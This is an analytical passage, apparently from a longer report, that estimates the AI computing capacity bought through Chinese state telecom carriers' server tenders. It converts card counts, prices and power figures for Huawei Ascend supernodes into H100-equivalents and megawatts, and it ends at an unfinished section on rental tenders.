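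The buyer's identity alone doesn't rule out Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 banned Nvidia chips in the carrier's network but couldn't physically locate them. The chips would fill four servers and might belong to a customer, since carriers also house and connect other companies' machines. Four servers' worth of smuggled chips is also far smaller than a public order for 5,248 servers.

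The most likely chip is therefore the Ascend 950, though part of the order may go to another Chinese make. The winners' names should help identify the chip once China Telecom publishes them. Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, used this method for the June tender, where the notice didn't name the processor models and Huawei didn't bid. The winners of the larger lot all belonged to the group of companies that build on Huawei's Kunpeng processors, so the processors were very probably Kunpeng.

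Even if the chip has been identified correctly, suppliers could switch to a newer one before the contract ends. City News Service reports that Huawei expects its next chip, the Ascend 960, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027 with double the performance. If China Telecom accepted it for half of the cards, the same 41,984 cards would have about 50% more computing power. This would require a change to the contract, since a tender normally fixes the product and its price, but suppliers could want one if Huawei moves its production to the new chip.

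### From cards to computing power

The best public source for the conversion factors is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which estimates the size of Huawei's data centre near Hohhot. The data centre's sixth building is due to open in early 2028 and will reportedly have room for 100,000 cards. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs and that about 76% of the space will be in use, as in the surrounding district, which gives about 76,000 chips.

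Epoch AI expects the building to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, raising the site from 104,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents and from 216 to 351 megawatts. Dividing the increases by 76,000 cards gives 0.49 H100-equivalents and 1.78 kilowatts per card.

Huawei's published speeds give almost the same computing factor. In September 2025 the company announced a cluster of about 520,000 Ascend 950 chips with 524 EFLOPS (Chen, 2025, *輝達最大威脅來了！華為2026年推全球最強AI集群 NVL576還未上市就已落後*), which is about 1 PFLOPS a chip, or half the speed of an H100. The agreement shows that the division is right but doesn't confirm the chip's real speed, because Epoch AI probably also starts from Huawei's specifications.

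Huawei has used the name Atlas 950 SuperPoD for both an 8,192-chip machine announced in 2025 and a 1,024-chip machine shown in 2026, so it is easy to divide by the wrong chip count. United Daily News gives the speed of the Ascend 950 supernode as 8 EFLOPS at FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. That is 0.98 PFLOPS a chip for 8,192 chips, but dividing by 1,024 gives 7.8 PFLOPS, about four times the speed of an H100 and far above that of any Ascend chip.

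For China Telecom's 41,984 cards, the factors give about 20,400 H100-equivalents and 75 megawatts of IT power. The result depends heavily on the chip:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per card | H100-equivalents for 41,984 cards | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.49 | 20,400 | 75 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 32,200 | 67 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 14,100 | 29 MW |
| Chinese GPU in H3C's 40-card supernode | 0.35 | 14,900 | Unknown |
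| Baidu Kunlunxin, average of chips sold | 0.13 | 5,400 | Unknown |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 1.00 | 42,000 | 52 MW |

The computing factors for the 910C, the 910B and Baidu's chips come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of the country's chips by the newsletter ChinaTalk. It lists 650,000 910Cs as 498,971 H100-equivalents, for example, or 0.77 each. Its Baidu figure averages chips of different generations, so the newest chips probably have a higher factor. H3C's factor comes from ITHome, which reports 28 PFLOPS at FP8 for the 40-card machine, or 0.7 PFLOPS a card.

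The power figures for the 910B and 910C assume the average for Horinger's first four buildings, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI estimates that the site uses both chips but doesn't give the split between buildings. The H100 figure covers only the servers.

In the table, the older 910C has a higher H100-equivalent rating than the 950DT. The 910C joins two processors in one package, and its 8-bit peak is for integers, which suit inference better than training. The 950 reaches its peak in FP8, which also suits training. The H100-equivalent counts both formats equally and ignores memory and links, where the 950 is stronger. ChinaTalk acknowledges a similar problem with Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China with a low peak speed and very fast memory, which it considers arguably better than an H100 for serving models. So 41,984 950DTs could well be more useful than the same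 number of 910Cs, although they would count as a third fewer H100-equivalents.

If the order goes to several suppliers with different chips, the cards have to be split by chip before the conversion factors are applied. Under China Telecom's rules, two winners would normally share the business 70% to 30%, or 60% to 40% if the runner-up's price is less than 0.9 times the leader's. Global Times reports that up to five suppliers can win, so the two-winner rule probably applies to only part of the tender or to one possible outcome. If 70% of the cards were 950DTs and 30% were the GPUs in H3C's machine, the total would be about 18,800 H100-equivalents, only 8% below the single-chip estimate, so the split between winners matters less than the main chip.

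### Number formats and usable speed

An EFLOPS figure is hard to interpret without its number format, because a company could announce several different figures for the same machines. At Huawei's stated speeds, the 41,984 cards would have about 41 EFLOPS at FP8 and 82 at FP4, which uses 4 bits per number. At FP16 they would have about 20, assuming the 950's speed halves from FP8 to FP16 as the H100's does.

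The worst error is to divide a figure in one number format by a figure in another. Dividing 41 EFLOPS at FP8 by the H100's FP16 speed of about 1 PFLOPS gives 41,000 H100s, twice the correct number. The same error is possible when comparing the new tender with China Telecom's total of 118.8 EFLOPS in mid-2026. The tender would raise that total by about 17% if the total is at FP16 and by about 35% if it is at FP8.

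These are all peak speeds, which no real job reaches. An article in United Daily News says the industry uses 30% of its computing power on average, and credits Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with raising that to over 70%. If both figures are right and apply to the new machines, the 41 EFLOPS at FP8 would deliver between 12 and 29 EFLOPS in practice. The 70% figure appears in a passage based on Huawei's own statements, so it's better to treat it as a best case. ChinaTalk notes that it is still unclear how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice, because Huawei's hardware has not been through an independent cluster rating that ChinaTalk cites.

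China Telecom's reported utilisation of about 94% probably measures something different from the lower figures, so they don't conflict. A cloud operator usually counts a server as in use when a customer has reserved it, even if its chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The cluster test in the November tender measures real performance before delivery, so its results, if China Telecom published them, would be better evidence of usable capacity than any specification.

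### From cards to megawatts

The 75 megawatts are less certain than the number of cards. Building 6 at Horinger was still under construction in August 2026, so its 135 megawatts are a forecast. At 1.78 kilowatts a card, eight cards account for 14.2 kilowatts, compared with up to about 10 for an eight-card H100 server. The figure is higher partly because Epoch AI's IT power covers all the computing equipment in the building, so the power per card includes a share of the network's power, which is large in a supernode.

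If the figure were as low as the H100 server's 1.25 kilowatts a card, the tender would need 52 megawatts. Assuming cooling and other losses add 20%, the 75 megawatts would become about 90 at the grid connection. Either result is less than the capacity of one of China Telecom's 16 hundred-megawatt-class campuses, if that rating means IT power. Because suppliers will deliver to several places, no single campus will add 75 megawatts of load, and anyone looking for such an increase would wrongly conclude that the servers never arrived.

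An estimate made by converting a tender with Epoch AI's Horinger numbers shares a source with Epoch AI's estimate of another Huawei site, so comparing the two is only a partly independent check. A power company's connection record or a tender for transformers would be more independent.

### What a card costs

East Money's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) reports the price that Chinese analysts usually quote. The broker Guolian Minsheng divided the roughly 11.7 billion yuan of China Mobile's October bids by 20,480 cards and got about 570,000 yuan per card, including switches and storage. China Telecom's ceiling of 614,000 yuan is 8% higher, but it includes value-added tax, which Dahua's filing suggests the China Mobile total excludes.

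| Purchase | Cards | Yuan per card before tax | Yuan per card with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, April and August 2026, bids | 10,048 | 333,000 | 377,000 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, average price to early 2026 | 384 | 346,000 | 391,000 |
| China Mobile, October 2026, bids | 20,480 | 569,000 | 643,000 |
| China Telecom, November 2026, ceiling | 41,984 | 544,000 | 614,000 |

On the same basis, China Telecom's ceiling is about 4% below China Mobile's price, and the winning bids cannot exceed that ceiling. If they were 10% below it, a card would cost about 553,000 yuan including tax.

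The bundled equipment explains only a little of the difference. China Telecom is buying one switch for every 112 cards, compared with one for every 46 in China Mobile's order, and one storage unit for every 382 cards, compared with one for every 250. China Mobile's October tender for AI storage had a ceiling of about 3.65 million yuan a set before tax. At that price, China Telecom's 110 units would cost about 450 million yuan with tax, or 11,000 a card. Even assuming a price of a million yuan for each of the 374 switches, storage and switches together would make up about 3% of China Telecom's ceiling. Almost all the money therefore goes on the servers and the links between their cards.

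The table's first two rows are for the older generation. United Daily News puts the average price of a CloudMatrix 384 at 150 million yuan, or 391,000 a chip. The article doesn't mention tax, and the table assumes that the price includes it. The cards in China Mobile's two smaller purchases, 10,048 for 3.35 billion yuan, cost nearly the same, and the quantities in the second purchase suggest the same machine. It totals 3,840 cards, enough for ten CloudMatrix 384s, and its lots and the winners' shares within them, including the 1,920 and 768 cards in the first lot, are also multiples of 384.

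By October the price before tax had risen by about 70%, which is hard to explain without a new chip. This supports identifying the chip in both autumn tenders as the Ascend 950. The higher price is puzzling, though, because the newer chip has a lower peak speed. China Telecom would pay up to 1.26 million yuan per H100-equivalent, against about 510,000 for a CloudMatrix 384. Buyers may be paying for memory, links and FP8 support, or the chip shortage may have pushed prices up. The autumn tenders may instead involve something faster than a 950DT, in which case the estimate of 20,400 H100-equivalents is too low, but the match with Huawei's 1,024-chip supernode makes that less likely.

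Epoch AI estimates that Building 6 adds $5.1 billion to the capital cost of the Horinger site, which is about $67,000 a card, or 456,000 yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. That is below China Telecom's pre-tax ceiling for equipment alone. Huawei would be expected to pay less, because it equips its own data centre and doesn't have to cover a server maker's margin or its own profit. But a researcher who multiplies cards by Epoch AI's cost per card will underestimate what a carrier pays.

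The price ceiling can also be used to check whether China Telecom can afford the whole quantity. CNFOL puts the company's planned capital spending in 2026 at about 73 billion yuan, with 35% for computing infrastructure. That share is about 25.6 billion yuan, almost the same as the ceiling of this one tender. The company can hardly spend a year's computing budget on it in the last weeks of 2026, so either most of the orders must fall in 2027 or the branches must buy less than the estimate.

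### Working backwards from a price or a speed

Errors in the price don't affect our estimate of the size of the N-series order, because China Telecom published the number of servers. They matter much more when a buyer publishes only an amount of money or a total computing speed, so the analyst has to run the formulas in reverse.

For example, China Broadnet tendered for at least 435 PFLOPS at FP16. One 1,024-card Ascend 950 supernode, with about 500 PFLOPS, would be enough. The budget of 720 million yuan would then come to about 703,000 yuan a card, including 4.9 petabytes of storage and a fast network. Two CloudMatrix 384s would also meet the requirement, but they would cost only about 300 million yuan. The budget therefore suggests the newer machine but doesn't prove it, since a budget can cover much more than the servers.

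The same calculation doesn't work for services. In the draft for Guangxi's government cloud, Guangxi Guoli Tendering set a ceiling of 15.22 million yuan for a second lot of 35 PFLOPS. That is nearly four times the first lot's ceiling per PFLOPS, so a standard price would badly misstate the size of at least one lot. The stated speed is the only safe starting point. The first lot's 354 PFLOPS at FP16 is about 360 H100-equivalents if the supplier uses chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits.

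Some of the amounts reported in the press were calculated with the formulas. Guolian Minsheng's figure of about 30 billion yuan for China Mobile's second batch is 52,160 cards multiplied by 570,000 yuan per card, so dividing it by the number of cards only gives back the price the broker started with. East Money's headline total of more than 55 billion yuan for the two carriers adds this estimate, which is probably before tax, to China Telecom's ceiling, which includes tax.

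When only a price is available, the chip's generation causes most of the uncertainty. East Money reports that Shanghai Pudong Development Bank awarded about 280 million yuan of Ascend supernode orders in November 2026. At the price of a CloudMatrix 384, that sum would buy about 720 cards, or roughly 550 H100-equivalents. At China Mobile's October price with tax, it would buy about 440 cards of the newer generation, or roughly 210 H100-equivalents. The order's computing power is somewhere in that range, which can't be narrowed without the model or the number of cards.

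## National tenders by the state telecom carriers

China's three state carriers have bought AI servers through national tenders since at least 2021, and from 2023 the purchases are frequent enough to form a time series. Most dates in the table are those of the tender results, values are in yuan, and a dash marks an entry without solid confirmation. "Probably Ascend" means that the winners or the quantities suggest Huawei's chips.

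| Date | Buyer and purchase | Quantity | Value | Chip platform | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | China Mobile, test network | 1,204 servers | – | – | – |
| Oct 2023 | China Telecom, training servers | 4,175 servers | About 8.4bn | 47% Chinese, the rest probably Nvidia | Include Shenzhou Kuntai |
| Feb 2024 | China Mobile, test network, lot 12 | 1,250 servers | – | Probably Ascend | Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu, FiberHome, Digital China |
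| Apr 2024 | China Unicom, AI servers | 2,503 servers | About 2.05bn | Probably Ascend | Kunlun Technology, PowerLeader, Hongxin Software, Changjiang Computing |
| May 2024 | China Mobile, AI computing centres | 7,994 servers | 19.1bn before tax | Probably Ascend | Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu, PowerLeader, Baixin, Changjiang Computing, Shenzhou Kuntai, Xiangjiang Kunpeng |
| Oct 2024 | China Telecom, servers of all kinds | 156,000 servers, AI share unknown | – | 67.5% Chinese | Include Shenzhou Kuntai |
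| Sept 2025 | China Mobile, inference | Six lots | Over 5bn with tax | CUDA 1.7bn, CANN 3.4bn | ZTE, H3C, Inspur; Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu, Changjiang Computing |
| Apr 2026 | China Mobile, supernodes | 6,208 cards | 2.06bn | Ascend | – |
| Aug 2026 | China Mobile, supernodes | 3,840 cards | 1.29bn before tax | Ascend | Changjiang Computing, PowerLeader, Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu |
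| Oct 2026 | China Mobile, new-generation supernodes | 20,480 cards | 11.6–11.7bn before tax | Probably Ascend | Huakun Zhenyu, PowerLeader, Huaqi Zhihui, Baixin, Shenzhou Kuntai |
| 16 Nov 2026, open | China Telecom, N-series supernodes | 5,248 servers | Ceiling of 25.8bn with tax | Probably Ascend | Bids due 7 December |
| 20 Nov 2026, open | China Mobile, second new-generation batch | 52,160 cards | About 30bn, estimated | Probably Ascend | Six or seven planned |

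### The early tenders

China Telecom's 2021–2022 server tender included 1,268 machines with graphics processors. In October 2023 the company named candidates to supply 4,175 AI training servers, more than three times as many, according to a note by the broker Tianfeng Securities relayed by Zhitong Finance. A Guosen Securities note on the trading site moomoo describes four lots, with air-cooled and liquid-cooled machines in both an "I series" and a "G series". The I series came with 1,182 InfiniBand switches. Guosen used the winning bids to estimate a total of about 8.4 billion yuan.

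Zhai and Fu (2024), analysts at Capital Securities, put the G series at 1,977 servers, or 47.35% of the total, and treat it as the Chinese-made part. The remaining 2,198 are in the I series. Nvidia is the main supplier of InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, so the I series was very probably for Nvidia's chips.

The Chinese-made servers were nearly half of the order by number but only about a third by value. *移动超25万台PC服务器集采开启，国产化率或再提升* (2024), another Tianfeng note, values them at about 2.8 billion yuan, or 1.4 million each. An I-series server cost about 2.5 million, including its share of the switches. The Chinese machines count as AI capacity, although Tianfeng calls them Kunpeng servers, which makes them sound like ordinary computers. Shenzhou Kuntai, which won more than 110 million yuan of business in the lots for Chinese machines, describes its AI servers as a combination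 of Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators.

On 17 October 2023, within days of the result, the United States widened its export controls to cover the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so some of the I-series servers may have arrived late, with other chips, or not at all. The 1,977 Chinese machines are the safer number for estimating what China Telecom installed.

China Mobile started with what it called a test network. Yang Jie's *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛* (2024), in the China Securities Journal, lists purchases of 1,204 AI servers in September 2023 and 1,250 more in January 2024. Chen and Liu's *中移动公布191亿AI服务器大单，高度重视AI算力投资机会* (2024), a Kaiyuan Securities note, lists the winners of the second purchase. Kunlun Technology, a server maker unrelated to Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, got 40.96%, Huakun Zhenyu 30.08%, FiberHome 20.48% and Digital China 8.48%. These percentages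 are a good check on the quantity, because they divide 1,250 into exactly 512, 376, 256 and 106 servers. At eight cards a server, the two purchases came to nearly 20,000 cards.

China Unicom's only AI-server tender in the series is the hardest to convert into a number of chips. Chen and Liu report that on 25 April 2024 China Unicom published the result for 2,503 servers and 688 switches, with an average winning bid of about 2.05 billion yuan. That is about 820,000 yuan a server, a third of what China Mobile paid a few weeks later. Either the servers had cheaper or fewer cards, or the bids didn't cover the whole order. At eight cards a server, the order would come to about 20,000 cards, but the price suggests they weren't the same cards as China Mobile's.

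China Mobile's next purchase, of 7,994 servers and related equipment, was the largest single AI-server tender in the industry at the time, as Yang noted when it opened. The winning bids totalled 19.104 billion yuan before tax, an average of 2.39 million yuan a server, or about 299,000 a card. Chen and Liu wrote that both the size and the unit price were above expectations. Kunlun Technology had the largest share (21.05%) and Xiangjiang Kunpeng the smallest (8.77%).

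Several of the seven winners build their AI servers around Ascend chips, and Xiangjiang Kunpeng is named after Huawei's general-purpose processor, so the order was very likely for Ascend servers. If so, the share of Chinese chips in the carriers' big AI tenders rose from about half in October 2023 to almost all in May 2024.

China Telecom's October 2024 tender is much less useful because the reported figures mix ordinary servers with AI servers, so they can't show how much AI capacity the company bought. Shenzhou Kuntai reports that 105,300 of the estimated 156,000 servers, or 67.5%, were Chinese-made models, up from nearly 20% in 2020 and 26.7% in 2021. It puts the share in the 2023 AI tender at close to 50%. These figures do show China Telecom moving away from foreign hardware.

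### China Mobile's inference tender

The tenders of 2023 and early 2024 were mainly for training. In 2025 China Mobile bought "general-purpose AI computing devices (inference type)" for 2025–2026. Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) gives the fullest account of the result. The six lots totalled more than 5 billion yuan including tax. Lots 1 to 4 required equipment for Nvidia's CUDA software platform and came to just over 1.7 billion yuan. Lots 5 and 6 were for Huawei's CANN platform and came to about 3.4 billion.

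| Lots | Winner | Estimated value, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 1–4 | ZTE | 885 |
| CUDA, 1–4 | H3C | 548 |
| CUDA, 1–4 | Inspur | 297 |
| CANN, 5–6 | Kunlun Technology | 837 |
| CANN, 5–6 | Huakun Zhenyu | 668 |
| CANN, 5–6 | Changjiang Computing | 597 |

The CUDA estimates add up to 1.73 billion yuan, which matches the reported total. The CANN estimates add up to 2.1 billion, about 1.3 billion less than the reported total. Wallstreetcn writes that the CANN winners "include" these three companies, so others may have taken the rest. But MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) names the same three as the winners of "a" CANN lot. The simplest explanation is that the two reports describe one CANN lot in detail and leave out some of the winners of the other. Adding up the named winners' amounts would understate the tender by a quarter.

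Most of the money in the CUDA lots probably went on Kunlunxin chips, although the lots look like an order for Nvidia's. Kunlunxin announced orders of more than 1 billion yuan from suppliers of China Mobile, including ZTE and H3C, the two largest winners of the CUDA lots, and no other tender in the series fits the announcement as well. If those orders were for this tender, Kunlunxin's chips account for well over half of the money in the CUDA lots, and at least 85% of the whole tender was spent on Chinese hardware.

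A large Nvidia order was also unlikely for political reasons. MLex reports that the carriers had occasionally bought foreign chips to meet customer demand, but that regulators had reportedly urged companies not to use Nvidia's H20 in government-related projects.

Press reports gave the tender's value but not the number of servers, so its size in chips is unclear. At China Mobile's 2024 price for training machines, 3.4 billion yuan would buy about 10,000 Ascend cards. Inference machines usually cost less, so the number was probably higher.

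Demand explains part of the move to inference. Xiang Ligang, who chairs an industry association in Beijing, told reporters that the success of the AI company DeepSeek had considerably increased the carriers' rental business that year, and that companies would need enormous amounts of inference (Wallstreetcn). Many smaller firms would rent that computing power instead of building their own data centres.

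### Ordinary servers reported as AI capacity

The carriers also run national tenders for ordinary servers, which the press often discusses together with the AI tenders. The most misleading case is China Telecom's purchase of 40,000 servers in June 2026 for about 11.5 billion yuan. It bought 28,000 servers with Arm processors and 12,000 with C86 processors, a Chinese family compatible with Intel's, and none of them is an AI server in the sense used here. Zhidongxi nevertheless listed the purchase as an example of the carriers expanding their AI infrastructure and called it the same size as China Mobile's October supernode purchase, which did cost almost the same amount.

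China Telecom's $1.7bn server purchase added no H100-equivalents. The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) nonetheless argues that a server order "is now an AI-infrastructure order", because AI agents and some kinds of training also need a lot of ordinary computing, for example to schedule work and move data. This is partly right, since a cluster of accelerators needs ordinary processors around it. But counting the purchase as AI capacity would nearly double the apparent size of China Mobile's October order. The purchase can also confuse anyone who estimates AI capacity from electricity use. If each machine draws 1 kilowatt, the 40,000 servers need 40 megawatts, more than half the estimate for China Telecom's November supernodes.

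Other tenders belong in the same category:

- China Mobile's 2026–2027 purchase of PC servers came to 17.7 billion yuan, as Jiujiu (2026) reported for C114 in *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？*. This is probably the tender for nearly 63,000 servers that The Next Web dates to April.
- China Unicom's 2025 tender was for 87,000 general-purpose servers, with a budget of 7.96 billion yuan. According to Peng (2025), in *Chinese Chipmakers Win Big as China Unicom, ICBC Award USD1.5 Billion*, it went to 11 manufacturers, and all but one lot was for Chinese processors.

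The price per server is usually enough to tell AI servers from other servers. China Telecom's non-AI servers cost under 290,000 yuan each and China Mobile's about 280,000, while China Unicom budgeted only about 91,000 each. An AI server in the 2024 tender cost more than eight times as much as any of these. A notice for tens of thousands of servers at a few hundred thousand yuan each is almost never for AI capacity.

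### Supernodes and the second batch

In 2026 China Mobile began to buy supernodes, which join hundreds or thousands of chips into one machine. According to a United Daily News report on the Ascend 950 supernode, Chinese companies turned to them because Huawei can't get the most advanced chip manufacturing, so a single Ascend chip has trouble competing with Nvidia's best. Supernodes make up for part of the difference, but they use a lot of electricity and floor space.

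The change also makes it easier to estimate computing power from the notices. The 2023 and 2024 tenders counted servers, and press accounts of the 2025 tender give only its monetary value. China Mobile's 2026 tenders count cards, so a reader of a supernode notice doesn't have to convert servers to cards first. China Telecom still counts servers.

China Mobile's April and August purchases were both on Huawei's CANN platform (Kuai Keji). On 20 November, the company opened its second new-generation batch, with 52,160 cards, eight times the April quantity. C114's *52160卡、近300亿元！中国移动启动第二批新一代AI超节点集采* (2026) reports that the company plans to choose six or seven winners. China Mobile didn't publish a price, and the widely quoted figure of nearly 30 billion yuan is an estimate from October's prices.

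If all the cards are Ascend 950DTs, the batch would add about 25,400 H100-equivalents and need about 93 megawatts of IT power. But the chip is less certain than in the October purchase. The October quantity exactly fills a whole number of Huawei's 1,024-chip machines, while 52,160 cards would fill 50 and leave 960 over. That total is a multiple of 64, the number of chips in one Ascend 950 cabinet, so some of the machines may be smaller than the maximum. Having six or seven winners also makes it more likely that some of the cards come from another chip maker. The remainder isn't strong evidence against Huawei, because the April purchase, which did use Ascend chips, would have filled 16 CloudMatrix 384s with 64 cards left over.

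The October purchase is the best guide to when the second batch will arrive. The candidate list took 29 days, and the formal award letters seem to have taken nearly four weeks more. Digital China announced only on 24 November, three weeks after Dahua announced its own win, that its subsidiary Shenzhou Kuntai had recently received an award letter. If the letter came shortly before that announcement, Shenzhou Kuntai's contract could be signed as late as about 24 December. Servers under a firm order to the company would then start running in late March 2027 instead of early March.

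At the same pace, China Mobile would name the second batch's candidates around 19 December and send the letters in mid-January 2027. With 30 days for the contract, 30 for delivery and two months for installation, servers bought in a single firm order would be running by about mid-May. The Lunar New Year holiday in early February could add a week or two. The 30-day delivery term comes from the October tender, and China Mobile may allow longer for an order this large. If the branches order in stages, the last cards could arrive in early 2028.

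Chip supply is a bigger problem for this batch than for the previous one. The three autumn tenders total about 114,600 cards, or 36% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026. Most of the chips could come from 2027 production, which should be larger, but supply would still be tight in the first months of that year.

In the October purchase, as in China Telecom's 2024–2025 tender, a winner's bid can be mistaken for the value of its award. 同壁财经's *神州数码：中标116.66亿元中国移动AI超节点设备采购项目* (2026) reported that Shenzhou Kuntai had won 11.666 billion yuan, but that was the company's bid for all 20,480 cards. Its 10% share is worth about 1.17 billion yuan.

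C114 describes the second batch as part of a shift in the carriers' priorities from training to inference. That is plausible, given the 2025 tender, but the same machines can do both, and Huawei sells its 950 supernode for both. The purchase alone doesn't show how China Mobile will use them.

### The lists of approved AI chips

In December 2025 the Chinese government also added AI processors to its Xinchuang procurement list for the first time, certifying them for official buyers. Xinchuang is a campaign to replace foreign technology in important computer systems. The only AI processors added were from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer.

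A second and separate list followed in May 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Two state bodies, one that evaluates the security of information technology and one that evaluates technology for protecting state secrets, certified nine chips from seven companies:

| Company | Certified chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
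| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX, Moore Threads | One each |

Cambricon and Kunlunxin were missing. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit a chip, so a missing chip hasn't necessarily failed the tests. The certificates are valid for three years.

Tom's Hardware describes the May list as a de facto catalogue for government agencies, centrally owned companies and other bodies that Xinchuang covers. The three carriers are centrally owned, so the list should apply to them. Private companies such as ByteDance are outside it unless they work on covered systems. The list limits which chips a buyer may choose but doesn't oblige anyone to buy a set quantity or by a set date, so it can't show how large future capacity will be. It can help identify a chip when a tender notice leaves out the model.

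It is unclear how strictly the list binds the carriers. The chip that best fits their autumn tenders, the Ascend 950, isn't among the nine that Tom's Hardware names. Huawei may have had it certified since May, or the carriers may treat the list as guidance. If a machine with Kunlunxin chips was among the winners of China Telecom's tender while Kunlunxin still had no certificate, the list would clearly not be a strict condition.

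The lists also came too late to have caused the change in the carriers' buying. China Mobile was probably ordering almost 8,000 Ascend servers in May 2024, 19 months before the first list. US export controls and pressure from regulators had already caused most of the change by then, and the lists made an existing practice closer to a rule.

### How fast the orders are growing

Because the purchases are counted in different units, the next table converts them into cards and H100-equivalents. It assumes that each server has eight cards, that the Chinese servers bought in 2023 and 2024 used Huawei's 910B, that the supernodes of April and August 2026 used the 910C, and that the autumn supernodes used the 950DT. It leaves out the I-series servers, the first part of China Mobile's test network and the inference tender because the number or type of their cards is unknown.

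| Purchase | Cards | H100-equivalents | Yuan per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, G series, Oct 2023 | 15,800 | 5,400 | 177,000 |
| China Mobile, lot 12, Feb 2024 | 10,000 | 3,400 | – |
| China Unicom, Apr 2024 | 20,000 | 6,800 | 102,000 |
| China Mobile, May 2024 | 64,000 | 21,700 | 299,000 |
| China Mobile, Apr and Aug 2026 | 10,000 | 7,700 | 333,000 |
| China Mobile, Oct 2026 | 20,500 | 10,000 | 569,000 |
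| China Telecom, Nov 2026, at the ceiling | 42,000 | 20,400 | 544,000 |
| China Mobile, Nov 2026, at the October price | 52,200 | 25,400 | 570,000 |

The prices are before tax where the sources make that clear, which they don't for China Telecom's G series or China Unicom.

The early purchases were surprisingly large. The first four rows come to about 110,000 cards in seven months, almost as many as the 114,600 in the three autumn 2026 tenders. The autumn tenders are about 50% larger in H100-equivalents and more than twice as large in money. The difference in value is mostly due to price, since a card in the autumn tenders costs nearly twice as much as in China Mobile's 2024 purchase. Measuring the growth of Chinese AI capacity by the value of the tenders therefore overstates it.

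The growth estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the early servers used 910B chips. If some used weaker chips, as China Unicom's price suggests, growth since 2024 has been faster than the table shows.

Between the two peaks, the series looks almost empty. China Mobile's inference tender and the supernodes of April and August 2026 are small by comparison, and China Telecom's 2024 tender can't be converted. Part of the explanation is that the carriers buy for two years at a time. China Mobile's 7,994 servers were for 2024–2025, so a quiet 2025 was to be expected. It is fairer to compare one buying period with the next:

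| China Mobile | 2024–2025 purchase | 2026–2027 purchases so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 64,000 | 82,700 |
| H100-equivalents | 21,700 | 43,100 |
| Value before tax | 19.1bn yuan | About 45bn yuan |

On this comparison, China Mobile has roughly doubled the computing power it orders, far less than the eightfold increase between its April and November tenders. The inference tender, which covers 2025–2026, falls between the two periods, and adding it to the first would slightly narrow the difference between them. Further orders in the year left in the second period could widen it. China Mobile plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027 (C114), and the tenders so far would use less than half of that even if it paid for them all in one year.

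The time of year may also exaggerate the jump from April to the following November. Five of the ten completed purchases in the series date from September or October, and the carriers opened the two pending tenders in November. China Mobile's general manager, He Biao, said in 2025 that the company uses the first half of the year for research, testing and preparation, and that spending picks up in the second (Wallstreetcn). This is only a tendency, since the other five purchases came between February and August, including the large one of May 2024.

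In late 2026, the two largest carriers opened tenders for about 94,000 cards within five days of each other, and China Mobile began a second batch before its first had reached the contract stage with every supplier. Both carriers are now buying 1,024-card machines, or parts of them, as standard equipment, and neither had bought supernodes on this scale before. These changes probably happened because Huawei's new machine became available and the carriers wanted to secure scarce chips early. If they were ordering early, the orders are a weaker guide to when the capacity will open.

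Unlike the other two carriers, China Unicom has no national AI-server tender in the series after April 2024. It may be buying in other ways, for example through its local branches or by renting, so the drop in its tenders doesn't prove that it has stopped building. Any total for "the three carriers" after 2024 covers only two of them.

### The national data-centre plan

The carriers' orders may be the start of a much larger build-out. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a draft 2-trillion-yuan ($295 billion) plan for new AI data centres. Huawei would supply most of the chips, according to TelecomTV. The government would pay mainly by issuing debt, including ultra-long special bonds.

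The plan builds on Six Networks, a programme of about 7 trillion yuan of investment in water, electricity, computing, communications, urban pipes and logistics. Six Networks was meant to complete a national computing network by 2030, and the new plan would bring that date forward to 2028. China Mobile's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, said in November that the company was carrying out Six Networks (C114), so the programme is linked to the carriers' current investment. But no published source so far connects the autumn tenders to the 2-trillion-yuan plan, which Bloomberg's sources said was at an early stage.

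Adding the 2 trillion yuan to the value of the tenders would count some of the money twice, since tenders are one of the main ways the carriers would spend it. The plan is more useful as a prediction to test. Spread evenly, it comes to 400 billion yuan a year. If half of that went on servers at the autumn prices, it would buy about 310,000 cards a year, nearly three times the total of the three autumn tenders, which the carriers may take until the end of 2027 to use up. Carrier tenders should therefore be much larger in 2027. If they aren't, either the money is coming more slowly or other buyers are spending it.

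Government funding could also improve the public record. Special bonds would probably count towards the share of public money that brings a construction project under the must-tender rule. The rule would then clearly cover server purchases for data centres built under the plan, while it may not cover today's national framework orders.

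## Tenders for rented computing power

China Unicom has held no national AI-server tender in the series since April 2024, but one of its subsidiaries is seeking a computing rental contract, which would let it use someone else's servers for a period instead of buying them. On 15 July 2026 the subsidiary, in the western province of Qinghai, invited bids to supply a 256-node cluster in the city of Xining for five years. Yan (2026), in *总预算约17.58亿元 青海联通绿电智算启动4608PFLOPS算力服务招标*, puts the budget at about 1.758 billion yuan and the required computing power at 4,608 PFLOPS (FP16).

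### How a rental dates capacity

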